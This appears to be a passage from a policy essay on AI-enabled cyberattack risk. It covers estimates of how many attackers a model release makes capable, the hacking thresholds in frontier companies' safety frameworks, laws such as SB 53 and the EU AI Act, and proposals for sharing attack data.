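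The case for release is much weaker if the release makes many individuals capable. By one estimate, if every professional hacker could release a worm, there is an 85% chance that at least one would do so within a year. If a quarter of them could, and they were as willing as the rest, the same estimate implies a 38% chance over a year, or about 11% in the first three months. But if only 8% of that quarter could build the rest of the worm, the chance in the first three months would be about 1%. Reasonable people could accept a 1% risk for the sake of better defences and reject an 11% risk.

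A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. If it doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth, it therefore has a reason to delay release when a few months of testing would reveal how many people the model makes capable of serious misuse. This reason is much weaker if nobody plans to run the tests, or if a similar model is already public.

### What company frameworks and laws count

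Frontier AI companies publish frameworks describing which capabilities would make them add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists its members' thresholds for hacking capabilities as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

| Company | What would cross the threshold | Attacker described |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping users discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge |
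| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | Automated break-ins at well-protected companies, rapid exploitation of critical unknown flaws, or widespread damage from fraud | None |
| Microsoft, "high" | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill |
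| Microsoft, "critical" | Meaningful help with exploiting major flaws, or new ways for experts to attack hardened targets | Low skill, or expert and well resourced |
| OpenAI, "high" | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale operations | None |
| OpenAI, "critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or running new kinds of attack, with little or no human help | None |

None of these thresholds includes a number of attackers, but the number matters indirectly. The Forum finds that most frameworks focus on models that help people with little expertise, which mainly increase the number of capable actors, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves, which mainly increase how many attacks each actor can attempt. A count of actors would not capture the second effect. In early 2025, for example, one criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent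 in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month.

Apart from Microsoft's, the thresholds barely cover highly skilled attackers, who may need less help but could do the most damage with it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to compare a small benefit to many novices with a large benefit to one strong group. One way is to compare expected harm. A thousand novices who each add $1 million of expected damage are equivalent to one group that adds $1 billion, although stopping them would take different policies.

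*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that company thresholds lack specific accounts of how harm would happen and that government thresholds are vague. It calls for numerical thresholds that allow for uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. A limit on the number of newly capable actors would be hard to enforce at present, because a developer could choose whichever estimate suited it. Requiring developers to publish the number they assume, and their reasons, would be more practical.

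Laws mostly leave these choices to the companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly by the damage from a single incident, which suits computer worms better than many smaller crimes. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not reach its $1 billion threshold, even though they would total $2 billion.

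The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for serious risks and reduce them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives guidance on how to comply, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that following it is voluntary. International commitments are no more specific about numbers. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments set the goal of identifying when risks from frontier models would become severe. Jackson and colleagues found that nobody had since published a universally accepted set of thresholds.

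### Which data-sharing rules would help?

Murray and colleagues had little public data on how many actors there are or how often they attack. Attackers rarely reveal how they are organised, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Published figures also leave out most failed attacks, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic.

A duty to report attacks confidentially, including failed ones, would supply some of the missing data. Police could also publish more from the records they seize from ransomware operators. The most useful figures would be how many affiliates were active each month and how many people shared each account, because the existing estimate of capable ransomware groups relies on guesses about both.

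AI developers could use a common definition of an actor when they report the misuse they detect, and include dates and enough protected identifiers to match cases between companies. Governments would need people who can use these reports. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists panels warned that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, while the public bodies responsible for oversight are short of resources.

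Better lists would still leave out people who have never attacked anyone, and the number of such people determines whether a release creates dozens of capable actors or thousands. The most relevant evidence on them would come from trials that measure what share of hackers at a given skill level can do a dangerous task with a model's help. A rule requiring developers to share the results would be especially useful if some of the hackers succeeded. Even a success rate of one in 100 among professional hackers would suggest at least 100 capable people, enough to make relying on deterrence alone look unsafe.
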